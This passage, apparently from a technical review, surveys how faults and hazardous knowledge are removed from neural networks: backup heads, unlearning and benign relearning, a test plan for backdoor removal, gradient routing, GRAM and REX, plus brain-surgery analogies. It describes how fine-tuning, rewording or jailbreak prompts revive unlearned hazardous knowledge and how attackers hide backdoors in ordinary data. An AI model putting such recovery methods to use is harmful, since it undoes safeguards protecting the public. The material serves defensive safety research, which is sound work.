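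The same arithmetic applies when the score measures a fault. If A and B can each produce a backdoor's output, removing only A leaves the backdoor intact, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that A isn't involved. If they overlap, removing A lowers attack success by 30 points, and B still accounts for the other 10.

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) measured how much the effects of features overlap in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the activity of genes in individual cells. He extracted the features with a sparse autoencoder, switched off related ones singly and together, and measured how much the features in a later layer changed. Switching off two features together had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects. For three features, the ratio was 0.59. If each feature alone had an effect of 10, two would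 have an effect of 14.8 and three an effect of 17.7, so the third would add only 2.9.

In the experiment with three features, the joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94 per cent of 5,000 measurements and larger in only seven. But Kendiukhov tested eight groups of three, and seven of them each came from a single biological process, where overlap is likely. He also measured changes inside the network, so the ratios do not measure how much worse the model would become at a practical task.

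*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured the effect of backup heads on the names task in GPT-2 small. Removing the three heads that do most to supply the right name reduces its margin over the wrong name, initially 2.57 logits, by only 0.28. Eight backup heads then raise their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

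Testing every possible group of heads would take far too long, so *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures each remaining head's ablation effect twice, with and without the main heads. A backup's effect grows when the main heads are gone. Ranking heads by this growth scored 0.941 for identifying the known backups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method using only the intact model scored 0.665. In the intact model, a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head, so no ranking based only on measurements of individual heads in that model is guaranteed to find it.

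The method's score depends on which heads are removed first. It fell to 0.40 when the researchers started with other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage. On a wider range of tasks, heads with more growth also tended to do more of the repair, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The ranking is therefore useful for making a shortlist, but the engineer still has to confirm each suspected backup by removing it.

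Some functions may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that four models used to represent whether something is alive, then searched the rest of each network for a replacement. The best candidates performed almost none of the original function. This does not rule out a backup spread thinly over many connections, or one that a different search method would find.

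### Unlearning and relearning

Many attempts to remove knowledge from a language model leave all its parts in place and change the weights they share. This is called unlearning. In its simplest form, gradient ascent, the engineer reverses ordinary training on the examples that the model should forget:

w_new = w + η · ∂L/∂w,

where w is a weight, L is the model's error on those examples and η sets the size of the step. Ordinary training subtracts the last term to reduce the error, while gradient ascent adds it to increase the error. But each weight also serves other knowledge, so many methods include a second term that keeps the model's other answers close to the original ones. An update can satisfy both terms by making an answer unlikely without erasing the associations behind it.

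Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested whether harmless training brings forgotten answers back. They started with a Llama 2 model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and used three methods to make it forget ten of the authors. They then fine-tuned it on one of two sets of examples. One set contained other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the questions about the forgotten names.

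Training on similarly worded questions restored the forgotten names more effectively than training on other facts about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few steps of training on the questions brought names back, while training on the other facts brought back none. SCRUB, another unlearning method, suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent did, but training on the similarly worded questions restored them completely.

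Yoon and colleagues explain this by dividing each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. Unlearning made the template much less likely but affected the name less. Training on other authors restores the template, and the name can then follow it. When the researchers rephrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, names and templates were suppressed about equally, and after 50 steps of unlearning the names did not return in their test.

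An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had led researchers to believe that training on related subjects causes the most relearning. Yoon and colleagues point out that its sets of related text were larger, so the models trained on them for more steps. They repeated the comparison with equal numbers of steps and 16 examples per step:

| Forgotten material | Maximum relearning steps | Examples processed at most |
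|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 9 | 144 |
| Harry Potter | 30 | 480 |
| Real-world knowledge (RWKU) | 4 | 64 |

Most of the advantage of training on related text disappeared. For Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler revived the forgotten answers about as well as text about the books. Yoon and colleagues counted the best result at any training step because recovery often peaked partway through. This makes relearning look stronger than a single test at the end would, but it suits a safety check because an attacker can also stop at the peak.

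*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a mathematical account consistent with these results. Unlearning can make the model less likely to express the knowledge while leaving the underlying structure in place. Training on harmless text can then strengthen this structure if it changes the weights in a similar enough way to the forgotten examples. The account covers only knowledge gained through fine-tuning, so it may not apply to what a model learned in its original training.

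Fine-tuning on the forgotten examples themselves is a harsher test. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) applied it to a Llama 2 model, using the same invented authors. After unlearning with several common methods, including gradient ascent, the model quickly recovered the knowledge. The paper's method, DareU, resisted recovery better, but not as well as retraining the model without the examples. Any model can learn the examples through fine-tuning, so recovery shows that knowledge had remained in the weights only if it is faster or more complete than learning in a model that never had the knowledge.

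Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, obtained similar results for knowledge from a model's original training. For every method they tested, fine-tuning restored at least 88 per cent of the accuracy the model had before unlearning, as long as the unlearning had not damaged its other abilities. According to Yoon and colleagues, Deeb and Roger could undo the unlearning of business questions by fine-tuning on other subjects, such as chemistry.

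None of these experiments removed a part of the network, so they do not show how often a fault returns after removal. Removing a part destroys whatever its weights contained. But if other parts hold traces of the fault, further training can strengthen those traces in the same way, including the brief retraining used to repair a pruned model. The next section covers networks whose training keeps such traces together in a removable part.

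### A test plan

The engineer should first run the prompts that revealed the fault on both the original and the repaired model, with the same settings. If the fault does not appear in n independent prompts, its true rate p could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence, because (1 − p)^n falls to 0.05 when p is about 3/n. With 300 prompts, this limit is 1 per cent, which could mean 10,000 faults a day in a service that receives a million similar requests daily.

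The probability of the faulty answer is also worth recording. If the model always picks the most likely token, a fall from 90 to 30 per cent can make the fault disappear from the output while much of it remains. Passing this test shows that the removal worked on known cases, but not whether the fault is gone or only suppressed.

The next test uses rephrased prompts and cases that played no part in finding or removing the fault. Yoon and colleagues cite several studies that recovered unlearned information by rewording a question, translating it or adding a jailbreak prompt, which is text designed to get round a model's safeguards. For a backdoor, the tester should vary both the trigger and the surrounding text. A pass shows that the repair does not depend on the original wording, but it provides no evidence about untried triggers.

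For the joint ablations, the engineer leaves the removed part out and ablates each remaining suspected component in turn. If the probability of the fault falls further, that component was contributing to it. If the fault comes back, the component was suppressing it, and the fault still exists elsewhere in the network. Measurements from before the removal are not enough, because a component that suppressed the fault in the intact model may now contribute to it.

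The same ablations can show that a useful ability no longer has a backup. For example, once the three main heads in GPT-2 small are removed, the names task depends on the eight backup heads, so removing those too would do much more harm than before. If no ablation changes the fault or a useful ability, no single remaining part has a large effect on either. A larger group of parts could still have a large effect together, as could a backup spread over thousands of connections.

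General ability needs its own test because a model that writes only nonsense would pass every test for the fault. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, after ordinary gradient ascent, the model assigned an average probability of only 0.004 to the correct answers about authors it was supposed to remember. Rephrasing the questions before unlearning raised the average to 0.06.

The tests should require the model to write long answers and working programs and to solve mathematics problems, because pruned models can keep their multiple-choice scores after losing the ability to write a solution. They should also check that the model still refuses harmful requests. Comparing the repaired model with copies that are missing the same number of randomly chosen parts of the same kind helps to distinguish the damage caused by removing these particular parts from the damage caused by removing that many parts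 of any sort. Good scores show that the tested abilities survived, but they are weak evidence that rare, untested abilities did.

Further training is the last test because it takes the most work and changes the model. The engineer should fine-tune separate copies on unrelated text, on harmless examples worded like the faulty ones, and on examples of the fault itself. Yoon and colleagues found that low-rank adaptation revived forgotten answers faster than training all the weights, so the test should include both methods. The engineer should check for the fault after every few steps and record its highest rate, then repeat the joint ablations, because a part that was not a backup before the training may have become one. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), the self-repair of one attention head grew during fine-tuning.

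A model that never had the fault should go through the same training for comparison. If the repaired model shows the fault after 20 steps and the comparison model only after 200, the repaired weights probably still contained much of it. Producing the comparison model by retraining a large model without the faulty data may be too expensive. The engineer can instead measure how quickly the repaired model learns an invented fault of similar difficulty, though it is hard to be sure that the two are equally difficult. If the old fault returns no faster than the model learns the new one, there is no sign that any of the old fault remains in the weights. This holds only for the kinds and amounts of training that the engineer tried, and a user who can change the weights may train the model for longer.

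## Training networks so that parts can be removed

Ordinary training can store unwanted knowledge anywhere in a network, so engineers who want to remove it have to search for it and then check for remaining traces. If they control the training, they can avoid the search by choosing in advance which part of the network will store the knowledge and deleting that part after training.

The simplest alternative is data filtering, which leaves the unwanted text out of the training data. A filtered model never learns from that text, so researchers use filtering as the standard that other methods should match. But a developer who wants to give the knowledge to only some users has to train several models. Filtering also works badly if it misses some of the text.

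### Preparing for random loss

Dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step, helps a network withstand damage but can make its knowledge harder to remove. Suppose each unit is off half the time. A fact stored in only one unit is available in half the steps. If four units each store it, at least one is on in about 94 per cent of steps (1 − 0.5⁴). Training therefore tends to spread each fact over several units, including facts that someone may later want to remove. This redundancy helps when a chip fails.

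To make knowledge removable, training has to collect it in a known part of the network and prepare the rest to work without that part.

### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) collects knowledge in one part of the network by controlling which weights each training example can change. The method leaves the forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient flowing back along each connection by a number α, which depends on the example. The gradient passes as usual if α is 1 and stops there if α is 0.

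Suppose a network has two hidden units that feed the same output, unit A for general knowledge and unit B for virology. When the network trains on a virology text, the engineer sets α, the multiplier on the error signal passing back through A's output, to 0. A still contributes to the prediction, but the error signal doesn't reach the weight leading into A. If ordinary training would have changed the weight into A by 0.06 and the weight into B by 0.03, only the weight into B changes, still by 0.03. General texts update both units. After training, the engineer deletes B.

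Cloud and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits. Their network compressed each image into 32 numbers and redrew the image from them. During training, images of 0 to 4 could change only how the network computed the first 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only the last 16. To test the separation, they trained a second network to redraw all the digits from the last 16 numbers alone. It could redraw 5 to 9 but drew almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. A network trained on only one of the two groups could still redraw the other with little error, so leaving out some digits would not have achieved this.

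Gradient routing can also collect related knowledge that nobody has labelled. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues let errors in predicting the word "California" pass back through only one entry of the residual stream in the middle layers. Words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became closely tied to that entry. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption, and suggest that the labelled examples build features in the chosen part that also help to predict related text. This would reduce the errors on that text, so the rest of the network would receive a weaker training signal to learn the same thing.

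Absorption is useful when labels are incomplete. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues tried to remove stories about forests and trees, which made up a fifth of a small model's training data. They added units to some layers, routed the labelled forest stories to them and deleted the units after training. When some forest stories had no label, this method removed more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories. With complete labels, the filtered model was the most resistant to relearning.

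In a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these units raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology text (by 1.69). The researchers then repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text and retrained it on two hazardous examples. After this, perplexity was still about 20 per cent above its original level on hazardous text, compared with 3 per cent on web text.

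The approach can also separate behaviours. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a small grid containing a wanted and an unwanted destination. The agent had a separate expert for each. When 5 per cent of the destinations had labels, the expert for the wanted destination did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels.

### Selective gradient masking

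In the example with two units, the weight from A to the output can still learn from virology texts, because the error signal reaches it before the point where α is 0. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, prevent this with selective gradient masking. For an unwanted text, the training program computes all the gradients as usual and then sets those of the general weights to zero, so the text can't change them. Gradient routing also distorts the gradients of earlier parts of the network, because it blocks the signal partway.

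Selective gradient masking also changes the forward pass. It sets the reserved weights to zero while the network trains on text labelled as general, so the other weights learn to work without them. Unlabelled text trains the whole network normally. The table shows how each kind of text affects the network with two units.

| Method and text | Is B active? | Weight into A | Weight from A | Weights of B |
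|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing, general | Yes | Changes | Changes | Change |
| Gradient routing, virology | Yes | Fixed | Changes | Change |
| Selective masking, labelled general | No | Changes | Changes | Fixed |
| Selective masking, labelled virology | Yes | Fixed | Fixed | Change |
| Selective masking, unlabelled | Yes | Changes | Changes | Change |

Shilov and colleagues tested how well this method copes with missing labels by training a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feedforward units for Spanish, then deleted these parts after training. In one test, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and 965,000 Spanish tokens.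 The unlabelled text therefore had about 0.7 per cent of its normal effect on the remaining weights. With filtering, it would have had its full effect, because an ordinary model learns from whatever the filter misses.

This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues also found that unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the reserved weights, as expected with absorption.

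In a more realistic test, they tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They compared masking with a weak filter, which left out the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, masking removed more biology than either filter, and it kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Masking also slowed learning, so the model needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general performance.

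Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology text and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model. One of the models had been treated with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which disrupts a trained model's internal activity on unwanted text.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover biology | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
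| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Part of this resistance may come from the masked model's slightly worse general performance. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general performance, the difference in resistance disappeared in the later stages of fine-tuning. Their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, so the results only measure how well the models predict text on a subject.

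### Several removable modules

A developer may want to withhold different subjects from different users. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each sensitive subject its own small module. Their method, GRAM, adds these modules to every feedforward network in an ordinary transformer. The output of the enlarged network is

h_out = Σ m_i · E_i(h_in),

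where E_1 is the core network, the other E_i are the modules, and m_i is 1 if part i is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. An operator who wants to serve a user without access to virology sets the virology module's m_i to zero.

During training, a text on a sensitive subject always updates the matching module. It also updates the core with a set probability, which was one half in the main experiment. A higher probability makes the model better at the subject but leaves more of the subject in the core. On some general texts, the training program switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with modules switched on.

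Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. They measured a model's knowledge of a subject by finding how far into its training an ordinary model reached the same loss on that subject. A compute ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts text on the subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60 per cent of its training. The ratio usually stays well above zero after a removal, because general text also teaches the model much of what it needs to predict specialised text.

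With complete labels, GRAM closely matched five separately filtered models using about a fifth of their training compute. Training a general model first and then adding a low-rank adapter for each subject worked about equally well, but unlike GRAM's modules, the adapters interfered with each other when several were on at once. Four modules that work in any combination give 16 (2⁴) versions of the model from a single training run.

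GRAM also did better when half the training data had no labels. Its compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Those two methods train the general model directly on unlabelled virology text, whereas GRAM turns on every module for unlabelled text, so the virology module can absorb part of what the model learns from it.

In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal became more effective as model size increased, both for GRAM and for filtering. Roland and colleagues suspect this is because larger models learn more specialized knowledge of a subject, which general text cannot supply. They ran the two largest sizes only once and did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Cloud co-wrote all three papers, on gradient routing, selective masking and GRAM,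 so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

### Experts trained on separate data

Another design gives each source of data its own expert. In *DEMix Layers* (2021), every feedforward layer has eight experts, one for each kind of text, such as legal documents or product reviews. A label on each training text determines which expert learns from it. Switching off the expert for one kind of text raised perplexity on that text from 18.2 to 28.5 on average. A model trained without that kind of text had a perplexity of 30.6, so switching off the expert removed most of what the model had learned from it.

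Deleting an expert did not necessarily remove everything, because all the kinds of text also trained the shared attention heads. The design also depends on complete labels. When Cloud and colleagues left some of the forest stories unlabelled, the general expert learned from them, and deleting the forest expert no longer removed the subject. Absorption can't prevent this, because the forest expert is off whenever the network processes an unlabelled story.

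In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of shared weights by freezing them. They first train a model on public text. Each owner of private data then receives a copy of this model and adds one expert, which starts as a duplicate of the public expert. The owner trains only the new expert and its row in the router on the private data. Because every owner trains alongside the same frozen public expert, the new experts can later work together, even though the owners never share data. Without training alongside the public expert, the combined model's average score was 38.8 instead of 46.7.

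The router usually has to learn from all the data at once, but FlexOlmo builds it from separate rows, one for each expert. Each row starts as an average numerical description of the expert owner's documents. The owner adjusts the row during training, and the developer combines the rows afterwards. To withdraw an expert, the developer deletes it and its row. No other weight has learned from the withdrawn data, so the deletion removes that data's influence completely. When Shi and colleagues withdrew the expert trained on news, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little.

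The guarantee covers only the data, so the model may still know the same facts from public text. An expert can also reveal some of its owner's documents while it is in use. Shi and colleagues gave several models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether they could reproduce what followed. The public model, which had not trained on these documents, produced near-copies of the continuation for 0.1 per cent of them, compared with 0.7 per cent for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert.

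Separation reduces performance somewhat. A four-expert version of FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 after a short round of router training on public data. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together averaged 46.3 with the same amount of computation, but 51.5 with twice as much.

### Whether experts separate on their own

Ordinary mixture-of-experts models already divide their work among experts, but not usually by subject. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested six groups of experts that seemed to specialise, and only the group for Arabic worked as a separate module. The groups for mathematics and programming shared much of their work. The group for Spanish failed on a different collection of texts because it shared experts with the Arabic group.

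*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) encourages experts to group by subject without labels. It assumes that most documents are about one subject. For each document, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens and picks the d experts with the highest averages. It then chooses each token's eight active experts from this pool.

Wang and colleagues found that a model trained with one pool size worked poorly with any other, so they chose the pool size d at random for each document, from 8 to all 127 experts the router can select. As with dropout, the network is trained to work without many of its parts, but the parts that stay available belong to the same subject.

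To test the result, Wang and colleagues kept only the most relevant experts for each subject. With a quarter of the experts left, an ordinary model lost about 10 percentage points and EMO lost 1. With an eighth left, they lost about 15 and 3 points. This shows that a small group of experts can handle a subject alone, but someone removing a fault would need evidence that the other experts contain no knowledge of the subject, which this test does not provide.

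### Moving knowledge in a trained model

Masking during the original training can't help with a model that has already been trained. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, therefore developed REX, which moves hazardous knowledge in a trained mixture-of-experts model into new experts and then deletes those experts. They tested it on biology and cybersecurity in three models. In one of them, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, REX added eight experts to the 256 already in each of the 40 layers.

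The new experts start as copies of the existing ones most closely linked to the hazardous subject. For each expert i, REX computes

Δ_i = f_i(hazardous) − f_i(general),

where f_i is the share of tokens for which the router selects the expert. An expert that the router selects for 30 per cent of both kinds of token has a difference of zero and is probably useful for everything. One that it selects for 12 per cent of hazardous tokens and 2 per cent of general ones has a difference of 0.10. REX copies the eight experts with the largest differences in each layer and weakens the originals so that they compete less with their copies. Setting the originals to zero would have severely damaged the model's general ability.

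The model then trains on both kinds of text, with gradients masked so that hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text updates only the original ones. The router trains on both, while the attention heads and other shared parts stay frozen. On general text, REX sets the router's scores for the new experts to minus infinity, so only the original experts process it. Since the original experts are no longer updated on hazardous text, they tend to lose the hazardous knowledge they had.

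Two added penalties train the router to keep the two kinds of text apart. The first depends on z, the average share of the routing weight that goes to the new experts:

- On hazardous text, the penalty is λ_h · max(0, τ_h − z), so it applies when the share is below a minimum τ_h.
- On general text, the penalty is λ_s · max(0, z − τ_s), so it applies when the share is above a maximum τ_s.

The constants λ_h and λ_s set the strength of the penalties. A small share can still hide a mistake, since the router may select a new expert and give it little weight. The second penalty, which applies only to general text, is therefore

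max(0, δ − (s − h)),

where s is the lowest score that gets an original expert selected, h is the highest score of any new expert, and δ is the required gap. If s is 2.0, h is 1.8 and δ is 0.5, the gap is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.3. The router needs this training because the scores of minus infinity apply only while REX is moving the knowledge. In normal use, every expert competes.

After this training, the new experts' share of the routing weight rose from 17–27 per cent to 65–76 per cent on biology text, and from 15–22 per cent to 35–47 per cent on cybersecurity text.

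### Deletion and cleanup

Jin and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Deleting the new experts lowered Qwen's score on the biology part, WMDP-Bio, only from 83.2 to 62.9 per cent. Much of the knowledge was still in the original experts and the frozen shared parts. REX therefore also needs a cleanup with RMU, which adjusts some of the remaining weights to minimise

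E_h‖φ(t) − c · u‖² + α · E_g‖φ(t) − φ₀(t)‖².

Here φ(t) is the model's internal activity for token t at a chosen layer, φ₀(t) is the same activity before the cleanup, u is a random direction, and c sets how far to push along it. E_h and E_g are averages over hazardous and general tokens, and α sets the importance of preserving general ability. The first term scrambles the activity on hazardous text, and the second keeps the activity on general text unchanged.

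The table shows Jin and colleagues' own results for biology in Qwen, in per cent. MMLU is the test of academic knowledge.

| Version of Qwen | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| New experts deleted, no cleanup | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| Cleanup of the original model, nothing deleted | 41.6 | 81.8 |
| New experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| The same model with the new experts put back | 80.8 | 80.1 |

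The paper's main result is that deleting the experts lowers WMDP-Bio by 48.4 points and MMLU by less than 3. This result compares the last two rows, where both models have already been through the cleanup. It shows that a developer can switch the knowledge on and off by adding or deleting the experts, which is useful for giving trusted users a fuller model. But the comparison overstates what deletion achieves alone. The complete procedure lowers MMLU by 5.2 points compared with the original model. Compared with cleanup alone, it lowers WMDP-Bio by a further 9.2 points and MMLU by a further 4.6.

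The effect of deleting experts does depend on which ones are deleted. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent, while deleting the same number of original experts at random left it at 78.9. MMLU scores were about the same after both deletions.

### Fine-tuning after REX

The advantage over cleanup alone is much larger after further training. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 250 million tokens of general instructions and answers, without the life-science material. They compared REX with nine unlearning methods that change existing weights, and excluded those that ruined the model. Gradient ascent, for example, lowered Qwen's WMDP-Bio score to 25.0 per cent but also lowered its MMLU score to 28.1. The table gives WMDP scores in per cent before and after fine-tuning.

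| Model and subject | REX | RMU | Lowest score of any usable baseline after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 32.4 → 42.8 | 44.1 → 78.3 | 76.0 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 29.6 → 55.0 | 37.4 → 82.0 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 33.6 → 41.3 | 29.2 → 60.8 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 28.2 → 27.3 | 27.5 → 40.6 | 40.6 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 26.3 → 29.8 | 35.7 → 51.2 | 40.1 |
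| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 29.4 → 34.0 | 26.8 → 35.7 | 35.5 |

RMU was the best usable baseline for biology in Qwen before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, REX had the lowest score in all six cases, though its margin in the last case was only 1.5 points.

These figures depend on when the deletion happens. Jin and colleagues put the new experts back before fine-tuning and deleted them again at the end. During fine-tuning, the router sent text related to the hazardous subject to these experts, so deleting them removed much of the relearned knowledge. When they instead fine-tuned the Qwen model without the new experts, its WMDP-Bio score rose from 32.4 to 63.0 per cent.

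The score of 42.8 per cent therefore applies to a developer who finishes all the training before releasing the model. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the deleted experts, so the rise to 63.0 is a better guide to what their fine-tuning might do. That is still below the 78.8 per cent Qwen reached after cleanup alone and the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on text chosen to restore the hazardous knowledge would be a harsher test than fine-tuning on general instructions.

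### Faults that nobody foresaw

All the methods for removing a chosen subject need someone to foresee the problem and label at least some of the text that causes it, though absorption reduces the number of labels needed. If an attacker hides a backdoor in examples that look ordinary, the training program treats them as general text and stores the backdoor in the part of the network that remains after removal. Labels also don't help with an error such as a wrong drug dose, because anyone who knew enough to label it could correct the text instead.

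Foresight is also not enough if wanted and unwanted knowledge overlap. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of what someone would need to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Intern-S2 scored 68.2 per cent on the biology and health subjects in MMLU after deletion and cleanup, compared with 85.8 per cent after cleanup alone. On all other subjects, it scored 83.2 per cent with deletion and 84.2 per cent without. REX therefore removed a good deal of legitimate biology along with the hazardous knowledge.

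The general knowledge that remains can help a user rebuild what the developer removed. Roland and colleagues limited their relearning tests to about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect that much more training would partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model. Shilov and colleagues expect that, as with filtering, a user could skip training, put the missing information in the prompt and have the model reason from it.

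## Whole redundant copies in brains, ensembles and groups of agents

In some systems, each of several modules can do the whole job. The two halves of a brain share many abilities, and several language models can answer the same question. An operator can then drop an entire faulty module without finding the faulty units inside it. But this only helps if the other modules don't have the same fault and can ignore the faulty one while it stays connected.

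### Silencing half of a mouse's frontal cortex

Lashley destroyed brain tissue permanently, but neuroscientists can now briefly silence part of a mouse's cortex with light, which excites modified inhibitory neurons that quieten their neighbours. Nuo Li and colleagues used this method on mice that had to remember for a short time whether to lick left or right, in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (2016). While the mice wait, the pattern of neuron activity in the premotor cortex on both sides of the brain depends on the planned direction.

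When the researchers silenced one side during the wait and then switched off the light, that side quickly returned to the pattern for the planned lick. When they silenced both sides, the difference between left and right plans did not come back. The intact side must therefore have supplied the missing information. Cutting the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres showed that each side can also hold a plan alone.

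A connection that allows repair can also spread damage. Suppose each side stores the plan as a number, +1 for right and −1 for left, and keeps moving part of the way towards the other side's number. If silencing sets one side to 0 while the other holds +1, both settle at +0.5, and the plan survives in a weaker form. If the damaged side holds −1 instead, both settle at 0 and the plan is lost. A weaker connection only delays the loss. The plan survives only if the healthy side moves less than the damaged one.

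Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) found evidence of such a gate in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*. They recorded from both hemispheres of mice at once while disturbing one. In some mice, the undisturbed hemisphere kept its memory of the plan, so the disturbance did not spread. This required the hemispheres to work as fairly separate modules, and mice differed in how separate theirs were. The hemispheres still coordinated their activity when neither was disturbed, which suggests the gate depends on the state of the incoming signal.

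The separation isn't complete. In *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making*, silencing this area on one side also silenced most neurons in the upper layers of the same area on the other side, but affected the deep layers less. *Modularity Induced Gating and Delays in Neuronal Networks* (Shein-Idelson, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) describes a simpler gate in rat neurons grown in a dish, where connected modules passed on strong bursts of activity more often than weak ones. Such a gate would stop a weak disturbance but let a strong one through.

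A healthy hemisphere can also take on work that it doesn't normally do. In *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, researchers silenced a motor area on one side of the brain. The matching area on the other side then encoded eye movements towards its own side and was critical to the recovery. Silencing does not injure tissue, so the takeover did not depend on the inflammation and regrowth that follow a stroke.

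Backups can also lie within the same hemisphere. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* reports that mice performed better with one of two forelimb areas silenced than with both. This could mean either that the second area is redundant or that other parts of the brain compensate. The same ambiguity arises when attention heads are ablated.

### Removing or disconnecting half of a child's brain

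Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy that starts in one half of a child's brain by removing that half (hemispherectomy) or by cutting its connections and leaving it in place (hemispherotomy). Engineers would call these excision and isolation.

The operation often stops the seizures, though they can return years later. *The role of early immunotherapy in Rasmussen's encephalitis* cites a study of 30 patients in which 81.5 per cent were free of seizures after one year, 63.6 per cent after five and 55.6 per cent after ten. *Two-year outcomes following modified transsylvian peri-insular hemispherotomy* reports that all 31 patients followed for two years were in the best outcome class, which means no disabling seizures.

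None of the patients in that series had seizures that started independently in the other hemisphere. Surgeons therefore operated on patients whose seizures had a single source, even though scans showed abnormalities on both sides in 10 of the 32. The good results apply to people whose remaining hemisphere does not have the same fault.

The two hemispheres are not full copies of each other. According to *Getting the best outcomes from epilepsy surgery*, patients lose fine motor skills in the arm and leg on the opposite side, but most who could walk before surgery still can. Patients' cognitive abilities are usually stable. In another study that the review of Rasmussen's encephalitis cites, 64 per cent of 44 patients had stable cognition after surgery and 54 per cent had stable gross motor function.

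One hemisphere of the brain can take years to take over language from the other. Varadkar and Tisdall (2016), in *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome*, describe six children who had the hemisphere dominant for language surgically disconnected between the ages of 4.1 and 8.4. Their verbal comprehension returned to normal over 3 to 8.3 years, but they remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words and producing sentences, which a test of comprehension alone would have missed.

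*Surgical Treatment of Pediatric Epileptic Encephalopathies* describes a review of 43 children in which the cause of the disease predicted later language better than age at surgery did. Age mattered only for children with acquired disease in the right hemisphere, and among them the older ones recovered better.

A faulty module that stays connected can do more harm than a missing one. Delaying surgery is harmful because the faulty hemisphere continues to disturb the healthy one. *Peri-Insular Hemispherotomy* cites a study of 25 children under three in which the only predictor of worse cognition that doctors could change was the delay between the first seizure and surgery. In *Outcomes of Disconnective Surgery in Intractable Pediatric Hemispheric and Subhemispheric Epilepsy*, the remaining brain worked better once the seizures had stopped.

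A slowly developing disease might give the healthy hemisphere time to take over before surgery. Rasmussen's encephalitis, a progressive inflammation of one hemisphere, is the natural way to test this. But four of the six children in the language study already had impaired language before their operation, so any takeover was incomplete by then. Slow onset is also hard to separate from age and cause. In *Pyramidal tract and alternate motor fibers complementarily mediate motor compensation in patients*, patients with developmental disorders had surgery at about 3 years old on average, and those with progressive disorders at nearly 18.

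### Copies of a model and separately written programs

Copies of a language model share every learned fault, but their answers can differ because most services pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A vote among several answers removes occasional slips, but it reinforces a mistake that the model makes most of the time. If a model gives the wrong drug dose in 60 per cent of its answers, a majority vote among three independent answers has a 65 per cent chance of being wrong, and adding more copies raises that chance.

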